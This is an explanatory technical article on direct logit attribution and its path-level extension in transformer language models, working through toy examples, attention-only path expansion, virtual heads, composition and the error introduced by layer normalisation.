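# Path-level direct logit attribution in small transformers

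## What does it mean for one part of a transformer to raise or lower a prediction?

A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Direct logit attribution measures how much the output of each part of the model raised or lowered the prediction of a given next word. The path-level version splits each part's contribution by the route that information took through the model. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained neural networks into algorithms that a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out most of the mathematics, using toy models of at most two layers.

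### From a sentence to a score

Someone who reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" may well expect "sat" to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this fragment as an illustration, and it is short enough to follow all the way through a small model.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with. Tokenisers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so " cat", with its leading space, is one token. If every word here is a single token, the text has nine tokens, counting the full stop. The vocabulary, the full list of tokens, has about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied.

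The model then looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix, $W_E$. In the typical model of that study, the vector has 768 numbers. Each of the nine positions carries a running vector of that length, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Layers never overwrite the stream, so they can remove something only by adding its negative.

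Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. For the position it is serving, a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including that one, and the weights sum to 1. These attention weights $A_{ij}$ come from comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position $i$ with a "key" vector at each source position $j$. The head also computes a "value" vector at each source, mixes the values according to the weights, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix:

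$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $h_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$. The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Full-size transformers alternate attention and MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues mostly left out the MLP layers because the nonlinear function makes them much harder to break into separate parts.

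After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream at the ninth position into one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

During training, the loss on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, and one that gave " sat" a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats if " sat" came next.

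### Taking the sum apart

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector that reaches the unembedding is the sum of the last token's embedding $x^0$, the output of every attention head at that position, and the output of every MLP layer there. Heads in the same layer contribute separately to this sum, although engineers usually describe them as a block, stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one piece per head, multiplying each head's result by its piece, and adding up the outputs.

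The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding:

$$\ell = W_U\Big(x^0 + \sum_h h + \sum_m m\Big) = W_U x^0 + \sum_h W_U h + \sum_m W_U m$$

with $h$ running over the heads and $m$ over the MLP layers. So each component has its own vector of logits, and these vectors add up to the model's logits. For a single token $t$, the direct contribution of a component with output $c$ is

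$$(W_U\, c)_t = w_t \cdot c$$

where $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$. The number is positive when $c$ points partly along $w_t$ and negative when it points partly against it. Computing it is what direct logit attribution amounts to. For a head, $c$ is $W_O r$, and Elhage and colleagues used the resulting expression, $(W_U W_O r)_t$, to show what one head in their two-layer model added to the logit of the true next token at successive words in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

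Components can be arbitrarily small, provided their outputs still add up. Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that an MLP layer's output is itself a sum with one term per neuron, so a single neuron has a direct contribution too. The split is exact, but most models rescale the residual stream before the unembedding (layer normalisation), and in those models it holds only if the scale is treated as a constant, fixed at its value from the run being analysed.

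The embedding's own term, $W_U x^0$, comes from the direct path, the one route that passes through no layers. It depends only on the current token, so at most it can encode which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". The name "unembedding" is slightly misleading, because $W_U$ is not the inverse of $W_E$, and applying it to the embedding of " cat" need not give " cat" back. A model with no layers would predict from this term alone, and training would push its prediction towards whatever usually comes after " cat".

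A predecessor of this idea is the logit lens, which a writer called nostalgebraist introduced on the forum LessWrong in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the readings from the middle layers often already look like reasonable guesses, and later layers refine them. Each reading is a running total, so it can show that the logit for " sat" has risen by layer ten, but not which heads and neurons raised it. Elhage and colleagues describe starting from the same observation, then deciding that the residual stream is the wrong thing to study because it is only the sum of what many heads and neurons have written. They unembed the individual terms of that sum instead. The two methods agree on a layer's direct contribution, which equals the lens reading after the layer minus the reading before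 it (again leaving aside any rescaling).

### What counts as up or down

A logit of 6 means nothing on its own. Adding the same constant $k$ to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^k$, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The probabilities do determine the difference between any two logits, because $\ln(p_a/p_b) = \ell_a - \ell_b$. A component's contribution to one logit also means nothing on its own, since a component that added 2 to every token's logit would seem to raise " sat" without changing the prediction.

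There are two standard remedies. One is to use logit differences, subtracting a component's contribution to a rival token from its contribution to " sat". The other is to centre each contribution by subtracting its mean over the whole vocabulary. The page *further comments* in the documentation for the interpretability software TransformerLens describes centring once, in the weights, by shifting $W_U$ so that the logits always average zero. Each contribution that passes through $W_U$ then averages zero too. Both remedies are linear, so the contributions still add up to the total.

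A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model has one attention head in the first layer, one in the second, and an MLP layer at the end.

| Component | " sat" | " ran" | " mat" | Mean | " sat", centred | " sat" minus " ran" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (direct path) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
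| First-layer head | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-layer head | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| MLP layer | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The softmax turns the totals into 92% for " sat", 8% for " ran" and about 0.1% for " mat". In the raw column, the MLP layer adds 2.5 to " sat", almost as much as the second-layer head. But it adds most of that to every token equally, and only 0.5 remains after either remedy.

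The embedding raises " sat" by 0.5 relative to the average token and lowers it by 1.0 relative to " ran". Both figures are correct. On these numbers, " ran" is a more common continuation than " sat" after " cat", and " sat" is much more common than " mat". Whether the embedding supports the prediction depends on what the prediction is compared with, so a claim that part of a model "lowers" a token is incomplete without a stated comparison.

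A negative centred contribution means that a component raised a token's logit by less than the average across the vocabulary, which does not imply that it lowered the logit. The second-layer head adds nothing to " ran", but its centred contribution to " ran" is −1.0 because it raises the average. The average also gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, although most have no chance of coming next. In a real model, a head that raised all verbs equally would have a large centred contribution to " sat" without helping to choose between " sat" and " ran". The logit difference is usually more informative when there is an obvious rival token. When there isn't, centring at least removes any shift shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities.

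Contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 while holding the others fixed raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6%. Saying that a head supplied some share of the probability of " sat" is therefore not meaningful in the way that saying it added 3 to the logit is.

### Direct contributions and total effects

The first-layer head has zeros all the way across the table, and it would be natural to call it idle. It may be indispensable.

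Small models with two attention layers use a pair of heads to continue repeated text. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads, and Olsson and colleagues later studied them in models of many sizes. At each position, the first head, a previous-token head, attends to the preceding token and writes information about it into the residual stream. At " sat", for example, it records that the preceding token was " cat". The second head is an induction head, and its query at the final " cat" matches keys that carry this record. It therefore attends to " sat" and copies it, which raises the logit of " sat".

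The record that makes this possible is at the third position, but the prediction comes from the residual stream at the ninth. There, the previous-token head adds only information about " The", the token before the final " cat". The record is not a term in the sum, so direct logit attribution cannot credit the previous-token head for it and gives all the credit to the induction head.

A component's total effect is the change in the output when we remove the component and recompute everything after it. The previous-token head's total effect can be large. Without its record, the induction head has no match, and Elhage and colleagues report that such heads then attend to the first token of the text and do nothing. In the invented example, the 3.0 from the second-layer head would vanish. If the MLP layer's output stayed the same, " sat" would drop to 3.0, below " ran" at 3.5. Its probability would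 fall from 92% to 37%, and the loss on it would rise from 0.08 to 0.99 nats. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of influence K-composition because the earlier head acts through the later head's keys, and they warn that anyone who overlooks it will misread the previous-token head completely.

A direct contribution of zero is not evidence that a component is unimportant. A large contribution is better evidence that a component matters, but it shows only where information about the answer enters the final sum, not how the component got that information.

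### Two routes inside one number

Even for the last step, a component's total can leave out a good deal. The second-layer head reads from the residual stream at " sat", which is already the sum of the embedding of " sat" and whatever the first-layer head wrote there. Once the attention weights are fixed, the second-layer head's output is a linear function of what it reads, so its contribution divides into one part for each term, as the final residual stream did.

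Suppose that the 3.0 the second-layer induction head adds to the logit of " sat" consists of 4.0 from the embedding and −1.0 from the first-layer head's record. The record then helps by directing the induction head's attention to the right position, but it also slightly lowers the logit of the right answer once the induction head has copied it to the end of the text. The table correctly lists the first-layer head at zero and the induction head at 3.0, but it has no entry for the −1.0. If the two routes had carried 3.0 and −3.0, the induction head would also have been listed at zero, and a researcher checking the list for the source of the prediction would have passed over it. To see either term, one has to follow each route separately from input token to logit.

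## How is a logit split across the paths of an attention-only model?

The 4.0 and the −1.0 that made up the induction head's contribution to " sat" each belong to a path. A path is a route from an input token to the logits, defined by the heads it passes through. In an attention-only model, every logit is a sum of such terms, which we get by multiplying out the model's equations. Elhage and colleagues leave biases and layer normalisation out of those equations, which keeps the algebra short.

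### Multiplying out the layers

Let $e_i$ be a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, holding a 1 for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The embedding of that token is then $W_E e_i$. A model with no layers unembeds it straight away:

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, e_i$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a square table with a row for each candidate next token and a column for each current token. Its column for " cat" holds every logit the model can give after " cat".

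Now add one attention layer. A head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ always occur together, so it is convenient to write $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The residual stream after the layer is

$$x_i^1 = W_E\, e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, e_j$$

and multiplying by $W_U$ gives the logits:

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, e_j$$

Elhage and colleagues use the term path expansion for rewriting the model from a product, with one factor per layer, into a sum, with one term per path from input to output. The direct path is the same as in a model with no layers, and each head adds one more path.

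The expansion also separates how a head affects the logits from where it attends. The matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is the head's OV circuit, which determines how attending to a token changes the logits. Its column for " sat" lists the change in every logit when the head gives all its attention to " sat". The QK circuit, $W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E$ with $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, scores each pair of receiving and source tokens, and a softmax over the source positions turns the scores into attention weights. Elhage and colleagues' models add position information only when computing queries and keys, so position affects the attention weights but has no path of its own to the logits.

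The receiving token appears only in the QK circuit and the predicted token only in the OV circuit, so one head cannot treat every combination of three tokens separately. Elhage and colleagues give the example that a head that raises the logits of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise those of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". They found many such errors by reading the expanded matrices. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so they searched for the largest entries.

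The sum over $j$ already runs over source positions, which means that each head's term splits further without any extra work. Write $s_j$ for the token at position $j$. What that token adds to the logit of a candidate $t$ through head $h$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)_{t,\,s_j}$$

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, call this kind of split "DLA (direct logit attribution) by source token". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give an equivalent formula and trace it to a 2023 paper by Ferrando and others. Each term is an attention weight times a virtual weight. The attention weight changes from text to text, while the virtual weight is fixed and can be computed from the parameters without running the model. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of each term is the sign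 of its virtual weight, and a head lowers a token's logit only if it attends to something whose virtual weight on that token is negative.

### Three tokens and one head

Suppose the whole vocabulary is A, B and C, and the residual stream has three numbers per position. The embedding $W_E$ is the identity matrix $I$, the unembedding $W_U$ is $-2I$, and the single attention head has $W_{OV} = -2I$. The input is A B A. At the last position, the head's attention weights on the three tokens are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

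The direct path is $W_U W_E = -2I$. The current token is A, so this path adds −2 to the logit of A and nothing to the others. The head's OV circuit is $(-2I)(-2I)I = 4I$, so each attended token raises its own logit by 4 times its attention weight.

| Path | Source token | Attention weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | A, position 3 | none | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | A, position 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
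| Head | B, position 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Head | A, position 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The head adds 2, 2 and 0 in total, which would leave A and B tied without the direct path's −2. The last token appears twice in the table. It lowers A through the direct path and raises A through the head, because the head attends partly to its own position. An attribution with a single number per input token would combine these two effects into −1.

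Only the product along the whole path, from token to logit, has a sign that is informative about the model's predictions. In the example, an output-value matrix of $-2I$ and an unembedding of $-2I$ together make a head that copies, even though the first appears to suppress whatever the head attends to and the second appears to lower every token that reaches it. The signs of the individual matrices also depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Reversing the sign of every number in the stream also leaves it unchanged. In the example, this reversal turns $W_E$ into $-I$ and $W_U$ into $2I$, leaves $W_{OV}$ at $-2I$ because that matrix both reads and writes, and changes nothing in the table.

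### Freezing the attention

The table assumes fixed attention weights, although the model computes them from the tokens. Elhage and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, meaning its complete set of weights, and the second forces each head to use its recorded pattern. The logits come out the same because each head receives the weights it would have computed anyway. With the weights held constant, each logit is a linear function of the tokens, so it can be split into a sum of path contributions. The path expansion is therefore exact for the text that produced the patterns.

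The table correctly accounts for the logits of the original run, but it can be wrong for any other text, because changing the input can also change the attention weights that the table holds fixed. Suppose the last A in the example gives a score of 0 to any A or C and a score of $\ln 2$ to any B. Exponentiating yields 1, 2 and 1 for the input A B A, which gives the weights 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Now change the input to A C A. With frozen attention, C takes the place of B, and the logits of A, B and C become 0, 0 and 2. In the real model, attention is recomputed, and because the three scores are now equal, each position gets a weight of one third. The logits are then 0.67, 0 and 1.33, so C leads A by 0.67 instead of 2.

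### Two layers and virtual attention heads

With the patterns frozen, a head is a linear operation on the whole residual stream: it mixes vectors across positions with $A$ and transforms each one with $W_{OV}$. Let $g$ stand for the operation of a first-layer head and $h$ for that of a second-layer head, and let 1 stand for skipping a layer by way of the residual stream. The two-layer model is then

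$$\ell = W_U\Big(1+\sum_h h\Big)\Big(1+\sum_g g\Big)W_E\, e$$

and the brackets multiply out as they would in school algebra:

$$\ell = W_U\Big(1+\sum_g g+\sum_h h+\sum_{g,h} h\,g\Big)W_E\, e$$

The 1 gives the direct path. The terms with a single $g$ or a single $h$ have the same form as the head terms of a one-layer model, and they describe what each head does with the original token embeddings. The terms $hg$ are new. Written out for the logits at position $i$, each of them is

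$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_k A^h_{ik}A^g_{kj}\Big)\, W_U W^h_{OV} W^g_{OV} W_E\, e_j$$

The first-layer head moves information from position $j$ to position $k$, and the second-layer head then moves it from $k$ to $i$. Elhage and colleagues call the combination a virtual attention head, because it behaves like one head with the attention pattern $A^h A^g$ and the output-value matrix $W^h_{OV}W^g_{OV}$. Its attention weights also sum to 1 and are never negative, so again only the matrices can make its contribution to a logit negative. For example, two successive previous-token heads form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw real heads that attend one token back but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this.

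The same multiplication works at any depth. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) showed this before Elhage and colleagues used it to interpret models. Each path contributes a product of attention patterns, which depends on the input, and a product of fixed weight matrices. Dong and colleagues also found that all the biases in the network combine into one constant term, because attention weights sum to 1 and mixing therefore doesn't change a vector that is the same at every position.

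Adding a second layer to the A B A model illustrates the extra paths. Suppose this layer has one head with $W_{OV} = 0.5I$ which, from the last position, attends only to the B at position 2, and that the first-layer head at position 2 divides its attention equally between A and B. Through the second-layer head alone, the virtual weight of a token on its own logit is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$. Through both heads it is $-2 \times 0.5 \times -2 = 2$, and the virtual head's attention is 0.5 on the first A and 0.5 on B.

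| Path | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| First-layer head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second-layer head | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| First-layer head, then second-layer head | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The two rows that end in the second-layer head add up to its direct contribution, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, where −1 and +1 cancel.

The second-layer head contributes the 1 for A even though it attends only to position 2, where the token is B. It raises A's logit and leaves B's unchanged because the first-layer head has already copied some information about A to position 2. A split by source position that goes back only one step would credit this contribution to B's position, while following the path back to its start credits it to A.

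One-step splits are the usual choice in large models, where full paths are hard to list. Chughtai and colleagues used them on Pythia-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model with MLP layers, with short prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each head, they compared how much the subject tokens ("The Colosseum") and the relation tokens ("is in the country of") contributed to the correct answer's logit. For some heads, the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation, and for others the reverse. For a mixed group, both contributed, and a single total per head would have merged the two contributions. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) also scores heads by what each source position adds to a logit. Chughtai and colleagues caution that their attribution to tokens mostly makes sense for short prompts, because in longer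 texts a model may move information to intermediate tokens and store it there, as the toy model does with A.

### Where the attention pattern came from

The path table gives no account of why the induction head attended to " sat" in the first place. Freezing the attention removes that question along with the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues answer it with a separate expansion, applied to the attention scores of a second-layer head. The query and the key both come from the residual stream after the first layer, so each of them is a sum of an embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. Writing $g_i$ for what head $g$ added at position $i$, the score that receiving position $i$ gives to source position $j$ is

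$$\Big(W_E e_i+\sum_g g_i\Big)^{T} W^h_{QK}\, \Big(W_E e_j+\sum_g g_j\Big)$$

With eight heads in the first layer, a second-layer head's attention score expands into 9 × 9 = 81 terms. One term compares the two tokens directly. Eight terms have a first-layer head's output on the query side only, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. Another eight have one on the key side only, which is K-composition, and induction heads rely on it. The remaining 64 have a first-layer head's output on both sides. Virtual attention heads arise from a third kind of composition, V-composition, in which the later head moves the earlier head's output.

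For the induction head, the term that counts has the embedding of the final " cat" on the query side and the previous-token head's record of the earlier " cat" on the key side:

$$\sum_k A^g_{jk}\,\big(W_E^T W^h_{QK} W^g_{OV} W_E\big)_{s_i,\,s_k}$$

Each diagonal entry of the matrix in brackets, which is a product of four matrices, pairs a token with itself. If these entries are large and positive, the score rises whenever the token before position $j$ is the same as the current one, which is the matching rule of an induction head.

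The scores can be expanded as exactly as the logits, but the expansion stops at the softmax. A term that adds $\ln 2$ to one score doubles that position's weight relative to every other position, which could raise the weight from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%, depending on the remaining scores. The record of " cat" therefore has no fixed share of the 4.0 in the path table, even though the 4.0 would largely disappear without it. Elhage and colleagues say that a V-composed pair of heads acts as a single unit, while Q- and K-composition do not reduce to anything so simple. Gradients do not easily solve this problem. They also observe that when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, its softmax is saturated and a small change to the key hardly alters the attention, so a gradient-based method would give the earlier token little credit for a match that depended on it.

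### Counting the paths and cutting them down

At each layer a path either passes through one of $H$ heads or skips the layer, so a model with $L$ layers has $(1+H)^L$ paths. Dong and colleagues give the number that pass through exactly $l$ heads:

$$\binom{L}{l} H^l$$

A model with two layers of eight heads has 81 paths: the direct path, 16 through one head and 64 through two. If we also split by source token, a prediction at the ninth token has 721 terms, because each of the 80 paths through heads has nine possible sources and the direct path adds one more term. A computer can list these terms quickly, and a person can sort through them. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers of twelve heads, which gives $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, paths through attention alone. Roughly three quarters of them pass through eleven or twelve heads.

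Because the terms add, researchers can group them in any way without changing the sum, though they lose detail. Grouping by the last head on the path gives each head's direct contribution, and grouping by the token where the path starts gives a total for each input token. Grouping by length, the number of heads on the path, is attractive because Elhage and colleagues have a procedure for measuring how much each length matters without listing any paths. Researchers hope they can leave out the long paths.

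Dong and colleagues found some evidence for that hope. They trained six-layer attention networks on three artificial tasks, then made predictions using only random samples of paths of the same length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorising random labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for finding the convex hull of a set of points. Long paths did little better than guessing. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), citing 2016 work on residual networks, likewise states that these networks often get most of their effect from a few fairly shallow paths. None of the three tasks was language modelling, though, and a path through one head can be less shallow than it seems, because the attention pattern of a head in the sixth layer may depend on everything in the five layers below.

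Another way to prune is to look at the weights and ask which pairs of heads are able to communicate. For V-composition, Elhage and colleagues used the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert W^h_{OV} W^g_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^h_{OV}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^g_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape, and used matching ratios for Q- and K-composition. Their original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, all of it K-composition. They later found that a bug had made the code compute a different quantity. The corrected diagram keeps that result but shows more composition overall, chiefly between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Even a correct ratio is only a first filter,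 since it takes no account of where the heads attend or of which vectors they meet in actual text.

*Observable Propagation* (2023) uses a greedy search instead. It first finds the $k$ components whose direct connections to the output have the largest effect. For each, it finds the $k$ most important ways to extend the path one step further back, then keeps the best $k$ of the $k^2$ resulting paths and repeats. The work grows linearly with path length, whereas the work of listing every path grows exponentially. But a greedy search can miss paths whose effects cancel. In the two-layer example, a search that ranked heads by what they add to the logit of B would discard the second-layer head, because its total is zero, and would miss the paths through it that contribute −1 and +1.

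*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured this kind of cancellation in eighteen trained language models, counting each MLP neuron and each dimension of an attention head as one component. The negative contributions to the predicted token's logit added up to a median of seven times the net total. Because of this cancellation, the number of components a prediction seems to need depends heavily on which total is used. Measured against the sum of absolute values, it was between 3,000 and 200,000. Measured against the net, 53 components were enough to account for 90% of a prediction in the twelve-layer model that Oskin studied most closely. Cancellation was far greater among the inputs a single neuron receives from earlier components, which a path expansion would have to break down next.

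The 53 terms don't show that the rest have no effect, because a short list of large positive terms can reach 90% of a small net total while thousands of other terms, positive and negative, roughly offset one another. Oskin tested an even shorter list by keeping eight components at the position of the prediction and setting all the others there to zero. The model still produced the same token, whereas keeping eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions. A few components can therefore be enough to produce the winning token, but this doesn't show that the discarded terms have no effect on any logit. In the A B A model, for example, the term that decides between A and B contributes nothing to the logit of B.

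### Computing the table on a real model

For a trained attention-only model with one or two layers, no pruning is necessary. The procedure follows the algebra:

1. Run the model on the text and cache the attention pattern of every head, together with the logits.
2. Store the token embeddings of all positions in one array, with a row for each position. This array is the first item on a list of summands. If the model also adds position embeddings to the residual stream, store them as a second array.
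3. Go through the layers in order. Apply every head in the layer to every array on the list, mixing the rows with the cached attention pattern and then multiplying by that head's $W_{OV}$. Add the new arrays to the list and keep the old ones, which stand for paths that skip the layer.
4. Take the row for the position of the prediction from each array, and multiply it by the row of $W_U$ for the token of interest. For a logit difference, use the difference between the two tokens' rows.
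5. Add up the results and compare the sum with the logit from step 1.

Each array must keep all its rows until the last layer, because a later head may read from any earlier position. In the toy model, for example, the first-layer output at position 2 contributed to the logits at position 3. Splitting by source token as well requires a separate starting array for each position, with every other row set to zero. These arrays pass through the same frozen maps. Biases require one more array.

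Keeping $W_O$ and $W_V$ separate takes less computation than multiplying them together. In the typical model of Elhage and colleagues, each head passes information through a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so two thin matrices can replace one large square one. For a single logit, working backwards takes even less computation. Multiplying the output token's row of $W_U$ by the $W_{OV}$ matrices along a path, starting with the last head, gives a vector whose dot product with any token's embedding is that token's virtual weight on the logit.

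The sum in step 5 should match the model's logit up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the usual cause is a missing bias, a missing position embedding or a layer normalisation that was not accounted for in step 3. The sum can match even when rows are mislabelled, since swapping the outputs of two heads would leave the total unchanged. Checking each head separately catches this error. The terms for all paths that end in a head should add up to the direct contribution computed from that head's cached output.

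## What happens to the split when the model has normalisation and MLP layers?

The procedure for an attention-only model needs changes before it works on most trained language models. Nearly all of these models normalise the residual stream at the input to each layer and again before the unembedding, and nearly all have MLP layers. With normalisation, the path terms still sum to the logits, but the meaning of each term changes. MLP layers are nonlinear, so the procedure can't trace paths through them as it does through attention layers.

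GPT-2 uses layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the residual stream, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMS normalisation, which many newer models use, has the same form but doesn't subtract the mean.

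In this formula, subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear, and $\beta$ only adds a constant, so a researcher can fold all three into the neighbouring weights and biases. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the division by $\sigma$ can't be folded in, because $\sigma$ depends on the residual stream of the particular run.

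The usual remedy is to record $\sigma$ at every position and every normalisation, then treat it as a constant, just as frozen attention treats the attention weights. The path from source token $s_j$ through head $h$ to the logit of $t$ then contributes

$$\frac{A^h_{ij}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)_{t,\,s_j}$$

where $\sigma'_j$ is the scale at the source position when the head reads it and $\sigma_i$ is the scale just before the unembedding. Both scales are positive, so the sign still comes from the virtual weight. In the computing procedure, the only change is to divide each row of an array by the recorded scale before a head or the unembedding reads it. The terms again add up to the logit exactly.

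### Why removing a path does not subtract its term

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. After RMS normalisation with $\gamma$ set to 1, the unembedding reads the first number as A's logit and the second as B's. The embedding writes (1, −1) and a head writes (6, 2), so the stream is (7, 1). Its RMS is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2}=5$.

| | A | B | A minus B |
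|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, divided by 5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Head, divided by 5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total (the model's logits) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Logits without the head, rescaled | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

With the scale held at 5, the head adds 0.8 to A's lead over B. Without the head, the stream is (1, −1) and its scale is 1, so A's lead grows from 1.2 to 2.0. The head therefore reduces A's lead by 0.8 overall, because it also makes the scale five times larger, which shrinks the embedding's contribution to the lead from 2.0 to 0.4.

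Removal effects don't add up to the logits either. Without the embedding, the stream is (6, 2) and A leads by 0.89, so removing the embedding reduces A's lead by 0.31. The two removal effects sum to −0.49, while A's actual lead is 1.2.

The size of the discrepancy follows from the algebra. Let $r$ be the final stream, $c$ the term that a path wrote into it, $w$ the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows, and $\sigma_{-c}$ the scale after removing $c$. Then

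$$\frac{w\cdot r}{\sigma}-\frac{w\cdot (r-c)}{\sigma_{-c}}=\frac{w\cdot c}{\sigma}+\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{-c}}\Big)\,w\cdot(r-c)$$

The left side is the path's true direct effect, $w\cdot c/\sigma$ is its fixed-scale contribution, and the remaining term is the error. The error grows with the change in scale and with the contribution of the rest of the stream. In the example, it is (0.2 − 1) × 2 = −1.6. A path with a fixed-scale contribution near zero can therefore have a real effect if it changes the scale of a stream that already strongly favours one token.

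### How large the error is in trained models

A fivefold change of scale is extreme. Baroni and colleagues measured the error from holding the scale fixed in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the scale, and compared the resulting change in the correct next token's logit with the head's fixed-scale contribution. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

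They ran the same comparison on a version of GPT-2 small without the division. Removing every division at once broke the model beyond repair, so they replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one normalisation layer at a time and fine-tuned the model after each step. The finished model had a loss of 3.08 nats on web text, compared with 3.01 for a control model fine-tuned for as long with its normalisation in place. The error was 0% in the model without the division, as it must be algebraically, and 58% in the control, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

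These percentages are for a single token's logit. By the formula above, the error depends on the rest of that logit, including any part that all tokens share. The shared part cancels in a logit difference, so the 49% doesn't apply directly to studies that use logit differences.

Some neurons affect the prediction mainly through the scale. Confidence neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer, have large weights and raise or lower all logits about equally. An equal shift wouldn't change the probabilities if the scale were fixed, so a fixed-scale split gives these neurons almost no credit, although they help to set how confident the model is. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with its average, the model's loss rose. The same replacement had no effect in the normalisation-free version.

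A normalisation-free model is useful for checking a particular claim if the mechanism survives the fine-tuning, but it is still a different model. Without normalisation, GPT-2 medium became overconfident, and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the vocabulary, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The original's exceptionally long residual vectors at the first position also disappeared.

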